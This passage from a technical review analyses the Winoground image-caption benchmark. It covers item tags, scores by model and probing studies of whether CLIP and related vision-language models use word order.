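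The group score is therefore suited to testing whether a model can judge a pairing on its own, as it must when checking a single caption or searching a large collection for a picture. It is still slightly lenient, because the cut-off can differ from item to item, whereas a real program would probably need the same cut-off for all of them. The joint matching score tests whether the model has any information that favours the right pairing. Such information is enough to sort two captions between two photographs, so this score is the better measure for testing the claim that a model has no relevant information at all.

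## Ambiguous, unusual and hard-to-see items

The scores reported so far are valid only if Winoground's answer key is right and the photographs contain enough information to find the answer. Diwan and colleagues checked this in 2022 by going through all 400 items, and found only 171 that they considered direct tests of how words combine. Flawed items don't explain CLIP's low scores, because its image and group scores are almost the same on those 171 items as on the full set. They do lower the scores of some stronger models.

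### How the items got their tags

Diwan and colleagues tagged the items themselves, in four passes. They first skimmed the dataset. One of them then studied every item and took 29 pages of notes, which the team condensed into six tags. The same person assigned the tags and the others checked them. If any two disagreed about an item, they all discussed it until they agreed. The paper does not report how often they disagreed, so it is hard to judge whether another team would choose the same tags. Checking existing tags probably also produces more agreement than tagging from scratch.

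| Tag | Items | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compositional | 30 | The swapped words change their meaning, so the captions are about different things | "shedding its leaves", against "leaves its shedding" |
| Ambiguously correct | 46 | On its own, at least one caption fits both images or does not quite fit either | "the person with the kids is sitting", against "the person is sitting with the kids" |
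| Visually difficult | 38 | A crucial detail is small, blurred or otherwise hard to see | which of two people has blue eyes and which has brown |
| Unusual image | 56 | At least one image is unrealistic or very unusual | a sad orange lollipop and a surprised red one, against the reverse |
| Unusual text | 50 | The wording is awkward or, less often, contains an error | "the brave in the face of fear", against "fear in the face of the brave" |
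| Complex reasoning | 78 | The answer requires common sense or knowledge of the world | which of two cups someone filled first |
| None | 171 | No special difficulty | the mug and the grass |

Items tagged non-compositional should be easier. In one, "leaves" is a noun in one caption and a verb in the other, so a model can match each caption to its image by subject without working out how the words fit together. Other items with this tag rely on compounds such as "banana split" or idioms such as "fishing for compliments".

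The other five tags should make an item harder. In the example with the cups, the model has to notice steam rising from one cup and infer that someone has already poured a drink into it. A second item requires reading the French words for hot and cold in a photograph, and a third requires counting to eight and knowing which numbers are odd.

According to the published list of item numbers, 55 items have more than one tag and one item has four. Of the 38 visually difficult items, 20 have at least one other tag, so a low score on them may have other causes than poor visibility. The list also has a few mistakes. It omits item 313 from both the tagged and untagged items. The paper describes an item about a cold-blooded lizard and a warm-blooded polar bear as an example of complex reasoning, but the list gives that item three other tags instead.

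### Scores by tag

Diwan and colleagues tested CLIP, the smaller version of UNITER, and LXMERT. Each cell gives the text, image and group scores as percentages.

| Tag | CLIP | UNITER | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compositional | 76.67 / 36.67 / 33.33 | 43.33 / 33.33 / 26.67 | 10.00 / 13.33 / 3.33 |
| Ambiguously correct | 30.43 / 15.22 / 13.04 | 30.43 / 13.04 / 8.70 | 10.87 / 2.17 / 0.00 |
| Visually difficult | 15.79 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 31.58 / 7.89 / 5.26 | 21.05 / 7.89 / 2.63 |
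| Unusual image | 25.00 / 8.93 / 5.36 | 19.64 / 10.71 / 5.36 | 12.50 / 7.14 / 1.79 |
| Unusual text | 30.00 / 16.00 / 10.00 | 18.00 / 8.00 / 2.00 | 10.00 / 6.00 / 0.00 |
| Complex reasoning | 24.36 / 7.69 / 3.85 | 29.49 / 6.41 / 3.85 | 16.67 / 3.85 / 1.28 |
| None | 30.41 / 11.11 / 8.19 | 35.67 / 10.53 / 7.02 | 19.88 / 4.68 / 4.09 |

CLIP beats chance on all three scores only on the non-compositional items. It passes the text test on 23 of these 30 items, far more than luck could explain. Its 11 passes on the image test could easily be luck, since random numbers would pass seven or eight. Diwan and colleagues take the gap between these items and the untagged ones as a sign that combining words is hard for CLIP. LXMERT has no such gap, passing the group test on one of the 30 non-compositional items and seven of the 171 untagged ones.

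CLIP and UNITER both have slightly higher image and group scores on the ambiguous items than on the untagged ones, so the ambiguous items don't explain CLIP's low scores. A model can still pass an ambiguous item because a caption can be true of both photographs but fit one better, and a small difference in similarity is enough.

CLIP fails both the image test and the group test on all 38 visually difficult items. Diwan and colleagues suggest that some of the photographs may not contain enough visual information for the model. That would explain why CLIP can't identify the correct matches, but a model that can't detect a detail such as eye colour and assigns scores at random should still pass the image test on nine or ten of the 38. The chance of passing none is about one in 56,000. Something else in the photographs, such as the image offsets described earlier, must be deciding the comparisons.

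These items may not be much harder for CLIP than the others. At its usual image score of 10.5%, CLIP would pass about four of them on average and would have about a 1.5% chance of passing none. UNITER and LXMERT each pass the image test on three.

Unusual images have a small effect at most. If CLIP did as well on the 56 items with this tag as on the untagged ones, it would pass one or two more of them. UNITER's image score is about the same on both sets. Thrush and colleagues have their own "symbolic" tag, for children's drawings and similar depictions, and their results on it are also mixed. People pass the image test on 26 of the 28 symbolic items, and CLIP passes it on only one. FLAVA's matching version and the large version of UNITER each pass eight, which is above chance and better than they do on the full dataset.

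Complex reasoning is the only category in which all three models clearly do badly. CLIP and UNITER each pass the group test on three of its 78 items, and LXMERT passes one.

### People who see one pairing at a time

The human baseline, a group score of 85.50%, comes from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thrush and colleagues accepted English speakers who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with a 98% approval rate. Applicants also had to pass a ten-question practice test with at most one mistake.

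People judged each image-caption pair separately, answering "Does the caption match the image?", and the share who said yes was the pair's similarity score.

As Diwan and colleagues point out, someone who answers this question perfectly can still fail an ambiguous item. Suppose the caption "the person with the kids is sitting" is true of both photographs, while "the person is sitting with the kids" is true only of the second. If every worker answers correctly, the scores are:

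| | C0 ("the person with the kids is sitting") | C1 ("the person is sitting with the kids") |
|---|---|---|
| **I0** | 1 | 0 |
| **I1** | 1 | 1 |

The second photograph has the same score with both captions, so the item fails the text test. The first caption has the same score with both photographs, so the item also fails the image test. The workers made no mistake, because they never saw the alternatives. Someone who saw the whole item could work out that the second caption belongs to the second photograph and the first caption to the first photograph.

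Ten workers are also too few to detect a slight preference reliably. Suppose that 90% of all possible workers would accept a caption with its own photograph and 80% would accept it with the other one. With ten workers per pairing, the caption's own photograph would get the higher acceptance rate only about 62% of the time, compared with about 97% with a hundred workers.

The human scores are lowest on the pragmatics items, which involve non-literal language or captions with two possible readings. The crowd workers scored 58.82% for text and 41.18% for both image and group. These percentages are very rough because there are only 17 items, of which the workers passed ten, seven and seven. Thrush and colleagues think ten workers probably missed slight preferences that their expert annotators agreed on.

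Models can also say yes too often in this format, as mPLUG-Owl2 did on the 26 "both" items. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* reports that Qwen2-VL, a stronger model in the same comparison, did better but still rejected only 27 of the 52 wrong pairings, so it answered all four questions correctly on at most 13 items. The crowd workers passed the group test on 15 of the same items, though each of their scores combined at least ten answers.

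### Could flawed items push a score below chance?

A model that assigns random numbers passes the image test on a quarter of items, whether or not they have a right answer. Adding ambiguous items on which a model guesses therefore moves its image score towards 25%. CLIP's image score is 10.50%, or 42 passes out of 400. If CLIP were guessing in this way on the 46 ambiguous items, it would pass 11 or 12 of them, and removing them would lower its score to about 8.6%.

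Flawed items could produce a below-chance score if models failed them every time. In the most extreme case, CLIP would fail every tagged item and guess on the 171 untagged ones. It would then pass the image test on about 43 items and the group test on about 28. CLIP's actual totals in the original paper were surprisingly close, at 42 and 32.

However, the passes are not where this explanation needs them to be. *Going Beyond Nouns With Vision & Language Models Using Synthetic Data* (2023) reports results for the same version of CLIP on both sets of items. Its scores are 31.25% for text, 10.50% for image and 8.00% for group on the full dataset, and 31.58%, 10.53% and 8.19% on the untagged subset. Subtracting one set of passes from the other gives the results for the remaining items:

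| Items | Text passes | Image passes | Group passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171 untagged | 54 (31.6%) | 18 (10.5%) | 14 (8.2%) |
| 229 others | 71 (31.0%) | 24 (10.5%) | 18 (7.9%) |

More than half of CLIP's passes are on items it was expected to fail every time. Removing the disputed items leaves CLIP's below-chance result almost unchanged. On the remaining, untagged items, its image score is 4.4 standard errors below chance and its group score is 3.0 below.

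The two rows match closely partly by coincidence, because the 229 other items include the 30 easy non-compositional ones. Without those, CLIP's image score on the remaining 199 items falls to 6% or 9%, depending on whether one combines Diwan and colleagues' results by tag with the original full-set score or with their own full-set score. The difficult items seem to lower CLIP's score slightly, but the non-compositional items raise it by a similar amount.

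The human results provide a check that does not depend on anyone's tags. The crowd workers passed the group test on 342 items, so people can identify the intended pairings in these items even when they see one pairing at a time. Even if all of CLIP's passes were among these 342 items, its image score on them would be only 12.3% and its group score 9.4%.

CLIP also fails many of the items that people find easiest. Thrush and colleagues counted the main predicates in each caption. For example, "water is in a bottle" has one, and "left is blue and right is red" has two. They also separated the 26 "both" items, which include short captions such as "watching the present" and "presenting the watch".

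| Items | People: group passes | CLIP: group passes |
|---|---|---|
| One main predicate (292) | 241 (82.5%) | 30 (10.3%) |
| Two main predicates (108) | 101 (93.5%) | 2 (1.9%) |
| "Both" swaps (26) | 15 (57.7%) | 10 (38.5%) |

The "both" items overlap with the other two rows. Of the three groups, this is the one where crowd workers score lowest and CLIP scores highest. Captions with two predicates are longer and more explicit, which may help people decide whether a caption is true, but CLIP passes almost none of these items. If unclear items were the main reason for CLIP's failures, it should score highest where people agree most with the answer key.

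### Stronger models gain from the smaller set

Removing the disputed items changes some other models' scores much more. *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (Herzig, Mendelson and colleagues, 2023) reports results for BLIP and its successor BLIP2, which adds a large language model. The paper on synthetic data also reports results for BLIP, and for CyCLIP, a variant of CLIP. In the table, "others" means all the items outside the untagged subset, and their scores are calculated by subtracting the passes as before.

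| Model | Image score: all / untagged / others (%) | Group score: all / untagged / others (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 10.5 / 10.5 / 10.5 | 8.0 / 8.2 / 7.9 |
| CyCLIP | 9.5 / 11.1 / 8.3 | 7.3 / 8.2 / 6.6 |
| BLIP (synthetic-data paper) | 18.3 / 25.1 / 13.1 | 14.5 / 21.1 / 9.6 |
| BLIP (Herzig and colleagues) | 19.2 / 23.8 / 15.8 | 15.0 / 19.2 / 11.8 |
| BLIP2 | 23.8 / 31.9 / 17.5 | 19.0 / 26.7 / 13.2 |

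Herzig and colleagues' percentages for BLIP and BLIP2 fit a subset of 172 items better than one of 171, probably because they counted item 313, which is missing from the published list, as untagged. The extra item makes no practical difference to the comparison.

In both papers, BLIP's group score rises from below chance (16.67%) on the full dataset to slightly above it on the untagged items. Both untagged scores are within two standard errors of chance, so they don't show that BLIP beats it. BLIP2's group score is about 3.5 standard errors above chance on the untagged items, compared with only 1.3 on the full dataset. A single score for all 400 items therefore understates BLIP2's ability.

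Ambiguity is not the main reason for these gains. BLIP's group scores by tag, from Herzig and colleagues, show that it does about as well on the ambiguous items as on the full dataset:

| Tag | BLIP's group score (%) |
|---|---|
| Non-compositional | 30.0 |
| None | 19.2 |
| Ambiguously correct | 15.2 |
| Unusual image | 14.3 |
| Visually difficult | 10.5 |
| Unusual text | 8.0 |
| Complex reasoning | 2.6 |

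The lowest score is again on the complex reasoning items, where BLIP passes two of 78. These items have right answers, but whether they belong in the test depends on its purpose. They are poor evidence of whether a model understands word order, since it could understand the caption about the cups perfectly and still not connect steam with a cup that someone has just filled.

Both papers also trained the models further, which raised their scores on the untagged items. Herzig and colleagues used scene graphs, which list the objects in an image with their properties and relations. BLIP's group score rose from 19.2% to 25.6% and its image score from 23.8% to 34.3%, but CLIP's group score rose only from 8.2% to 8.7%. The other paper used computer-generated scenes with detailed captions. BLIP's group score rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, and CLIP's from 8.2% to 9.9%. The untagged items are evidently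 not impossible, but CLIP's group score stayed well below chance after either kind of training.

Models that pass most items have a different set of failures. *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task* (2023) analysed the errors of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can answer questions about images. GPT-4V reached a text score of 80% with image descriptions and step-by-step reasoning. Its remaining difficulties included photographs from the same shoot, pragmatics, sizes and amounts, weight, and the order of events. It also had trouble with spatial relations from the point of view of an object in the picture, such as what is on a person's own left rather than the viewer's.

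Crowd workers' text score on the pragmatics items was only 58.82%, so some of GPT-4V's errors on these items may be reasonable disagreements with the answer key. Diwan and colleagues recommend reporting a model's results separately for each of their tags. This matters more for a model that scores 80%, and so has 80 failures to explain, than for CLIP, which fails the text test on at least 275 items and does no better when the disputed items are removed.

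## Does failure show blindness to how words combine?

CLIP's low Winoground scores don't prove that it is blind to how words combine, because passing an item also requires several other abilities. Later experiments found that CLIP's vectors record some arrangements, such as which object has which colour. But its similarity scores reflect little of this information, even on items with no other obvious difficulty.

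### The argument and its gap

The argument from failure to blindness has four steps:

1. The two captions in an item contain the same words.
2. Only a model that uses the arrangement of those words can pass the item.
3. CLIP fails most items.
4. Therefore CLIP doesn't use the arrangement.

In all but the few Winoground items with swapped morphemes, the two captions contain the same words in a different order, so a model that ignores word order always fails them. Thrush and colleagues designed the test with this in mind.

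The fourth step doesn't follow from the others. A model has to use the arrangement to pass, but using it doesn't guarantee a pass. Similarly, a learner has to know the road signs to pass a driving test, but may know them all and still fail because they can't park.

| What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Register the arrangement in the caption | tell "a mug in some grass" from "some grass in a mug" |
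| Register the arrangement in the photograph | tell which thing is inside the other |
| See the relevant detail | make out a person's eye colour |
| Know the relevant facts | link steam with a hot drink |
| Connect the caption to the photograph | match the word "in" to the layout of the scene |

A fault in any row of the table can make a model fail. A large image offset can also make it fail the image test, even when none of those faults is present.

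CLIP is not literally blind to how words combine. An order-blind model would have a matching margin of exactly zero on nearly every item, but CLIP's margin is positive on 64.5% of them. It is still unclear how much of the information in the words' arrangement CLIP uses, and where it loses the rest.

### Finding the right photograph among 800

Diwan and colleagues tested whether models could find a caption's photograph among many, instead of choosing between two. They scored all 800 photographs against all 800 captions, then checked how highly each correct match ranked.

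| | CLIP (%) | UNITER (%) | LXMERT (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right photograph ranked first | 32.9 | 20.1 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Right photograph in top two | 54.4 | 31.4 | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| Right photograph in top ten | 81.3 | 55.3 | 26.5 | 1.3 |
| Right caption ranked first | 27.4 | 16.4 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Right caption in top two | 47.9 | 28.7 | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| Right caption in top ten | 78.4 | 55.4 | 15.6 | 1.3 |

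A model could get 100% on the top-two measures without using word order, by returning both photographs (or both captions) from the right item. CLIP has the right photograph in its top two for 54.4% of captions, and LXMERT for only 10.1%. For the other captions, at least one photograph from a different item must have outscored the right one. Blindness to word order therefore can't fully explain some failures. LXMERT's Winoground scores are especially poor evidence about word order, because it usually can't find the right subject.

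These misses don't directly explain the failures on Winoground, where the model only has to compare two photographs that show much the same things. Photographs from other items may also fit a caption fairly well, and a photograph that scores highly with most captions can rank above the right one.

The results also differ between models with similar Winoground scores. In Diwan and colleagues' runs, CLIP's group score was only 2.25 points above UNITER's, but CLIP was far better at finding the right photograph. They suggest that CLIP's advantage comes from the amount of training data: 400 million images for CLIP, 4.2 million for UNITER and about 180,000 for LXMERT.

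### Recognizing the parts of a caption

A model may also fail because it doesn't recognize the individual things a caption mentions. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the difficulty comes from handling those things together.

The researchers built captions from lists of the objects, attributes and relations in photographs, such as "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room. There is a ceiling." They made wrong versions by replacing one element at a time, for instance "sofa" with "chair". A model passed the complete caption if it ranked the original above every wrong version. They then tested the same replacements in short captions, such as "There is a sofa in the image", and counted a pass only if the model got every one right.

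The table shows how many percentage points higher the models scored on the short captions. NegCLIP and CE-CLIP are versions of CLIP with extra training on wrong captions.

| Model | Objects and attributes | Objects and relations | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 2.4 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| NegCLIP | −2.7 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| CE-CLIP | −20.3 | −5.0 | −5.7 |

Handling all the elements together is usually harder than handling them separately, but often by only a few points. The models also fail on the separate elements. In captions with all three kinds of element, each additional attribute made the models less accurate at spotting a wrong attribute, by 2.6 to 4.1 points depending on the model, while each additional object made them slightly more accurate.

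This could help explain why CLIP passes the group test on only two of Winoground's 108 items with two main predicates, whose captions contain more to keep track of. But Gandhi and colleagues replaced words instead of swapping them, so a model that ignores word order could in principle get everything right. Their results show that recognition is part of the problem, but not how much harder it is to use word order.

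### Training on Winoground itself

Winoground provides no training examples, and models score each image-caption pair separately. Diwan and colleagues tested whether these conditions explained the models' failures by training probes, which are small classifiers used to find information in a model's existing representations.

The researchers used UNITER and LXMERT, which each produce one vector for an image and caption together. A probe received two of these vectors, one for a correct pairing and one for an incorrect pairing, and had to choose the correct one. The two pairings shared either an image or a caption. The researchers trained the probes on 300 items and tested them on the other 100, with 11 training runs for each kind of comparison. As a control, they reversed the right answers on a random half of the items, which left no consistent rule to learn.

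| | Test accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 48.5 to 54.5 | 42.2 to 58.5 |
| UNITER | 52.2 to 59.5 | 44.0 to 54.8 |

Guessing would score 50%, and UNITER's probes scored only slightly above that in every run. Diwan and colleagues conclude that the models' joint vectors may not contain the information needed for Winoground, but they acknowledge that a different probe might find it.

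That possibility is important because the probes had four layers and more than three million adjustable numbers, but only 300 training items. A network of that size can memorize its training items without finding any rule that works on new ones. The experiment rules out an easy fix for UNITER and LXMERT, but it is weak evidence that the information is missing.

### Paraphrased captions

If models fail because the captions look too much alike, rewording them should help. Diwan and colleagues generated up to 22 variants of each caption using synonyms, slang, automatic paraphrasing, changes in sentence structure, and translation into German and back. For example, they reworded "a human viewing a cat on a screen" as "a person who looks at a cat on a screen".

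They first tested whether the models distinguished variants of one of an item's captions from variants of the other. For each item and each model layer, they used a linear classifier to look for a flat boundary that fully separated the two sets. As a control, they repeated the test with the same variants split into two random groups.

| Model | Variants perfectly separated (%) | Random groups perfectly separated (%) |
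|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 81.3 | 10.9 |
| UNITER | 84.7 | 19.0 |
| CLIP | 3.5 | 0 |

They then included the variants in the similarity score:

new score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × combined score of the variants

The combined score was the average or the maximum, and λ was between 0 and 1. The researchers chose the settings that gave the best group score on the same 400 items. This favours the new method, because λ = 0 restores the original score.

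| Model | Change in text score (points) | Change in image score (points) | Change in group score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | +0.25 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| UNITER | −0.25 | +2.00 | +1.00 |
| CLIP | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

UNITER had the largest gain in group score, at four items. LXMERT and UNITER could distinguish the reworded captions but still couldn't match them to the right photographs. Diwan and colleagues therefore suspect that the models fail mainly at joining text to image, and less at understanding the text.

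A test of the models' internal layers gives this some support. Diwan and colleagues trained another probe to recognize which of two captions a variant came from, and tested it on held-out items. Its accuracy rose through the early layers of LXMERT and UNITER. In LXMERT it started to fall at the layer where image information enters the text, and in UNITER it fell in the last two layers.

The experiment has two important limits. Some variants changed the caption's meaning, such as one that replaced the cat with a lion, and the resulting harm may have cancelled out any benefit. The researchers also varied only the captions, and they acknowledge that the fault could lie in how the models represent the photographs.

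CLIP doesn't fit the argument as it stands, because its variants were almost never separable. If its text network can't distinguish the captions, better matching won't help. But the 3.5% is weak evidence that it can't. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a flat boundary can normally divide a few dozen points into any two groups, yet the classifier never separated CLIP's random groups, probably because CLIP's vectors lay too close together for a classifier that tolerates some errors. The probe that was tested on new items, and could also use curved boundaries, beat chance by about 10 points on CLIP's text representations.

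### Colours and objects

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) provide stronger evidence that CLIP records some arrangements, in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They used computer-generated scenes of two objects, with captions such as "red cube and blue sphere". For each kind of object, they trained one linear probe on CLIP's image vectors and another on its text vectors. A probe for cubes, for instance, had to name the cube's colour, which takes more than knowing that the scene contained red and blue.

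They also used CLIP's ordinary similarity scores to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped. The last column shows the results of the same test after a correction described below.

| Scenes | Probe on image vectors (%) | Probe on text vectors (%) | CLIP's choice of caption (%) | Choice after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 96 | 100 | 58 | 95 |
| Animals, appearance tied to position | 99 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
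| Animals, colour independent of position | 95 | 100 | 50 | 94 |

Chance accuracy is 12% to 25% for the probes and 50% for the caption choices. The probes could detect which colour went with which object from either vector, yet CLIP chose between the captions at close to chance.

The formula for a dual encoder's matching margin shows how both results can be true:

m = (I0 − I1) · (C0 − C1)/2

The difference between the image vectors and the difference between the caption vectors may both clearly reflect which object is red. But if the two differences point in unrelated directions, their dot product is close to zero. Koishigarina and colleagues found that the directions used by the image and text probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.20.

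Their correction multiplies the caption vector by a matrix A, which turns it towards the directions used for images:

s_ij = I_i · (A C_j)

They trained the matrix using captions with swapped colours as wrong answers, and left CLIP unchanged. The similarity between the probes' directions rose to between 0.65 and 0.78. A matrix trained on COCO's photographs and reordered captions also raised CLIP's accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions from 62% to 74%. NegCLIP, a fully retrained version of CLIP, gets 75%.

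A successful probe doesn't prove that a model uses the information the probe finds. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders only to list the colours in a scene, a task that doesn't require recording which object has which colour. Probes for those pairings still scored 66% on the image encoder and 85% on the text encoder. The matrix is better evidence because it turned the information into correct matches.

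The matrix also works mainly for pairings of colour and object seen in training. In the main tests, every colour had appeared with every object during training, though not in every combination of two objects. On a set with some pairings withheld from training, such as brown cubes, accuracy was only 1.29%.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, offer an explanation. They found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of a vector for each object:

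scene ≈ v(red cube) + v(blue sphere)

This lets a probe identify the objects. But if v(red cube) were simply v(red) + v(cube), swapping the colours would leave the total unchanged:

v(red) + v(cube) + v(blue) + v(sphere)

The pairing must therefore depend on the difference between v(red cube) and that simple sum. Uselis and colleagues found no simple rule for this difference in CLIP, which seems to have learned each combination largely separately. If so, its image and text networks are unlikely to agree on unfamiliar combinations. Dual encoders that the researchers trained from scratch learned a general rule once the training scenes covered enough combinations, so the dual-encoder design doesn't prevent it.

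None of these experiments used Winoground, whose captions also swap verbs, prepositions and whole phrases. The closest test on Winoground used a scoring formula that Anudeep and Poddar trained on ColorSwap. The formula also places a matrix between the image and caption vectors, but it hardly raised CLIP's group score.

### Relations between objects

Success with colours doesn't carry over to relations. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained their matrix on ordinary COCO captions, CLIP's score on the spatial test WhatsUp stayed at 31%. When they trained the matrix on spatial examples, the score rose to 54%.

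Garg and Shani tested whether CLIP's text network encodes relations by replacing one relation word in a description and checking whether a probe could identify the new one. The probe was right about 99% of the time when it used the model's representation at the relation word itself, but only about 13% of the time when it used the vector for the whole text. A simple count of the words scored 43%, and guessing would score 6%. CLIP evidently encodes the relation word but loses most of that information when it condenses the text into one vector. However, the descriptions had up to five sentences, and the loss was smaller when the researchers kept only the changed sentence.

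Winoground's two captions rearrange the same words instead of replacing one. Garg and Shani also tested rearrangement, using 1,280 short captions such as "cat on mat" and versions with the two objects swapped. A probe on CLIP's caption vector told originals from swapped versions 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for a word count. They consider this an upper limit on how much CLIP records about word order, because the probe might partly recognize which version is more plausible.

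The result could also underestimate CLIP. Nothing in the grammar of "mat on cat" marks it as the swapped version, so a probe can only identify it by learning which arrangements people usually describe. The probe might therefore fail even if the caption vector recorded exactly which object was on which. A probe trained to identify the object on top would be a fairer test, like the one trained to identify the colour of the cube.

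### A probe that stayed at chance

Anudeep and Poddar reached a more pessimistic conclusion about CLIP's vectors. They trained a small neural network on SugarCrepe to judge whether an image and a caption matched, using CLIP's vector for each, and then tested it on images it had not trained on.

| Wrong caption | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Swaps two objects | 50.0 |
| Swaps two attributes | 51.5 |
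| Replaces an attribute | 50.0 |
| Replaces an object | 58.2 |
| Replaces a relation | 61.0 |
| Adds an attribute | 70.5 |
| Adds an object | 80.5 |

They take the first two rows to mean that choosing captions more accurately requires more than these single vectors. But CLIP's ordinary similarity score uses the same vectors and, without any training, picks the right caption in about 63% of SugarCrepe's swap questions. The two tasks differ slightly, since the probe judged each caption separately and CLIP compared two. Even so, the vectors must contain some information that the probe missed.

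The probe got only 50% on replaced attributes (third row), so it is probably a poor probe. Even a model that ignores word order could detect a replaced attribute, and CLIP's similarities are right on about 80% of SugarCrepe's replacement questions overall. The probe had to learn from a few thousand examples how to compare two vectors given side by side, while CLIP's similarity score has that comparison built in. The test for swapped objects also had only about 49 images.

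### Comparing parts instead of single vectors

CLIP's networks produce a vector for each patch of an image and each piece of a caption, then condense these into one vector for the image and one for the caption. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the more detailed vectors would give better matches. They trained a small transformer to compare them, leaving CLIP's networks unchanged, and trained the same kind of transformer on the usual single vectors.

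The table shows results after training on COCO. The rendered scenes are pairs of near-identical computer-generated images whose captions swap colours, sizes, materials or quantities. PE (Perception Encoder) is a newer dual encoder.

| Method | CLIP: SugarCrepe swaps (%) | CLIP: rendered scenes, group score (%) | PE: SugarCrepe swaps (%) | PE: rendered scenes, group score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
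| Ordinary similarity | 63.3 | 1.4 | 76.8 | 8.5 |
| Retraining the whole model | 68.9 | 1.4 | 76.1 | 8.3 |
| Transformer on single vectors | 63.5 | 1.2 | 68.0 | 1.9 |
| Transformer on detailed vectors | 76.3 | 15.1 | 80.6 | 30.0 |

Only the detailed vectors brought a large improvement on the rendered scenes, so the extra transformer alone can't explain it. CLIP's group score of 15.1% is still below the usual chance level of 16.67%, and part of the gain could come from smaller image offsets. Those offsets can't affect SugarCrepe results, because each question has only one image. CLIP's rise there from 63.3% to 76.3% means it chose the right caption more often.

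The single vectors still seem to hold some of the information. Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix used only these vectors and reached 74% on the same kind of question after training with reordered captions. Miranda and colleagues' single-vector transformer also improved, to 68.8%, when its training included wrong captions and images. A scoring method only learns to use the information if the training examples require it.

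Another of their experiments needed no training. A program divided a caption such as "a black cat and a white dog" into "black cat" and "white dog", then matched each phrase to the most similar part of the image. On the rendered scenes, this raised CLIP's group score from 1.5% to 76.5% for colours, but only from 0.2% to 4.7% for sizes, and lowered it from 3.3% to 2.5% for quantities. The program also does part of CLIP's task by working out which adjective belongs to which noun, so CLIP only has to recognize, for example, a black cat.

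Anudeep and Poddar tested LLaVA on Winoground. LLaVA is a generative model that uses the detailed vectors produced by the image network in CLIP ViT-L/14. Its text score was 46.75%, compared with 28.25% for CLIP with the same image network. This suggests that the detailed vectors help, but LLaVA also replaces CLIP's text network with a large language model, which could account for much of the improvement.

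### The evidence for a real weakness

CLIP passes the text test on 23 of the 30 items tagged non-compositional, but only 52 of the 171 untagged ones. In both groups, each item's two captions use the same words, and the scoring is identical. The difference of 46 percentage points is more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. On Winoground's 26 "both" items, many of which have short captions like "presenting the watch", CLIP passes the text test on one more item than the crowd workers. CLIP can evidently tell apart two captions with the same words when the swap changes what the words refer to.

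The original argument is sounder when limited to the untagged items, which, if the tags are right, don't depend on tiny details or unusual knowledge. When CLIP picks the wrong caption for one of these items, it probably didn't register the arrangement in the caption or in the photograph, or didn't connect the two. Caption offsets, unlike image offsets, also affect the text test, but a model that made good use of the arrangement would have larger margins to overcome them.

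The comparison can't show which of the three causes is responsible. Non-compositional items often have photographs of different subjects, such as a fire truck and a burning truck, so they are easier for the image network as well as the text network. The experiments with colours point to the connection between the two networks. Those with relations suggest that CLIP also loses information when it condenses a caption.

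For anyone who uses CLIP to search for photographs, the similarity score matters more than the exact cause of the failure. Information that only a trained probe can extract doesn't affect the search results. Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix makes some of that information usable, but with the matrix trained on COCO, CLIP's accuracy at naming the main object in photographs from ImageNet, a standard recognition test, fell from 56% to 46%.

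## Generative models and the effect of how the question is put

Models that write text about images have raised the best group score on Winoground from 14.50% in 2022 to 69.75% in 2025. They don't normally produce a similarity score, so researchers have to derive one from the models' answers or from the probabilities behind them. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) calls this "not straightforward". The group score of one model, LLaVA-1.5, ranges from 10.0% to 29.8% depending on how researchers question it.

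### The probability of the caption

A generative model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. To score an existing caption, a program shows the model the image and reads off the probabilities of the caption's own tokens. Lin and colleagues call the result VisualGPTScore. For a caption with m tokens, it is

s_ij = [P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(token m)]^(1/m)

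where each probability depends on the image and the preceding tokens. The exponent 1/m turns the product into an average, so a caption doesn't get a lower score merely for being longer.

This score's weakness is that a common sentence gets a high probability with almost any image. A model may score "people are cooking in a kitchen" higher than "people are posing in a kitchen" even when the people are posing. In Winoground, the more common caption can score higher with both photographs, so the model fails the text test on that item.

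Lin and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the caption's own probability:

corrected score = P(caption | image) / P(caption)^α

Setting α = 0 applies no correction, and α = 1 applies the full correction. By Bayes' rule, P(caption | image) / P(caption) equals P(image | caption) / P(image), so full correction ranks the captions for a given image by how probable they make that image. The researchers estimate P(caption) by showing the model random noise instead of a photograph. One to three noise images worked as well as thousands of training images.

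Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the mug item:

| | C0 (mug in grass) | C1 (grass in mug) |
|---|---|---|
| **I0** (mug in grass) | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| **I1** (grass in mug) | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Random noise | 0.10 | 0.05 |

C0 has the higher score with both photographs, so the item fails the text test. Dividing each column by its noise value gives 2.0 and 1.2 for the first photograph and 1.2 and 2.0 for the second, so the item passes.

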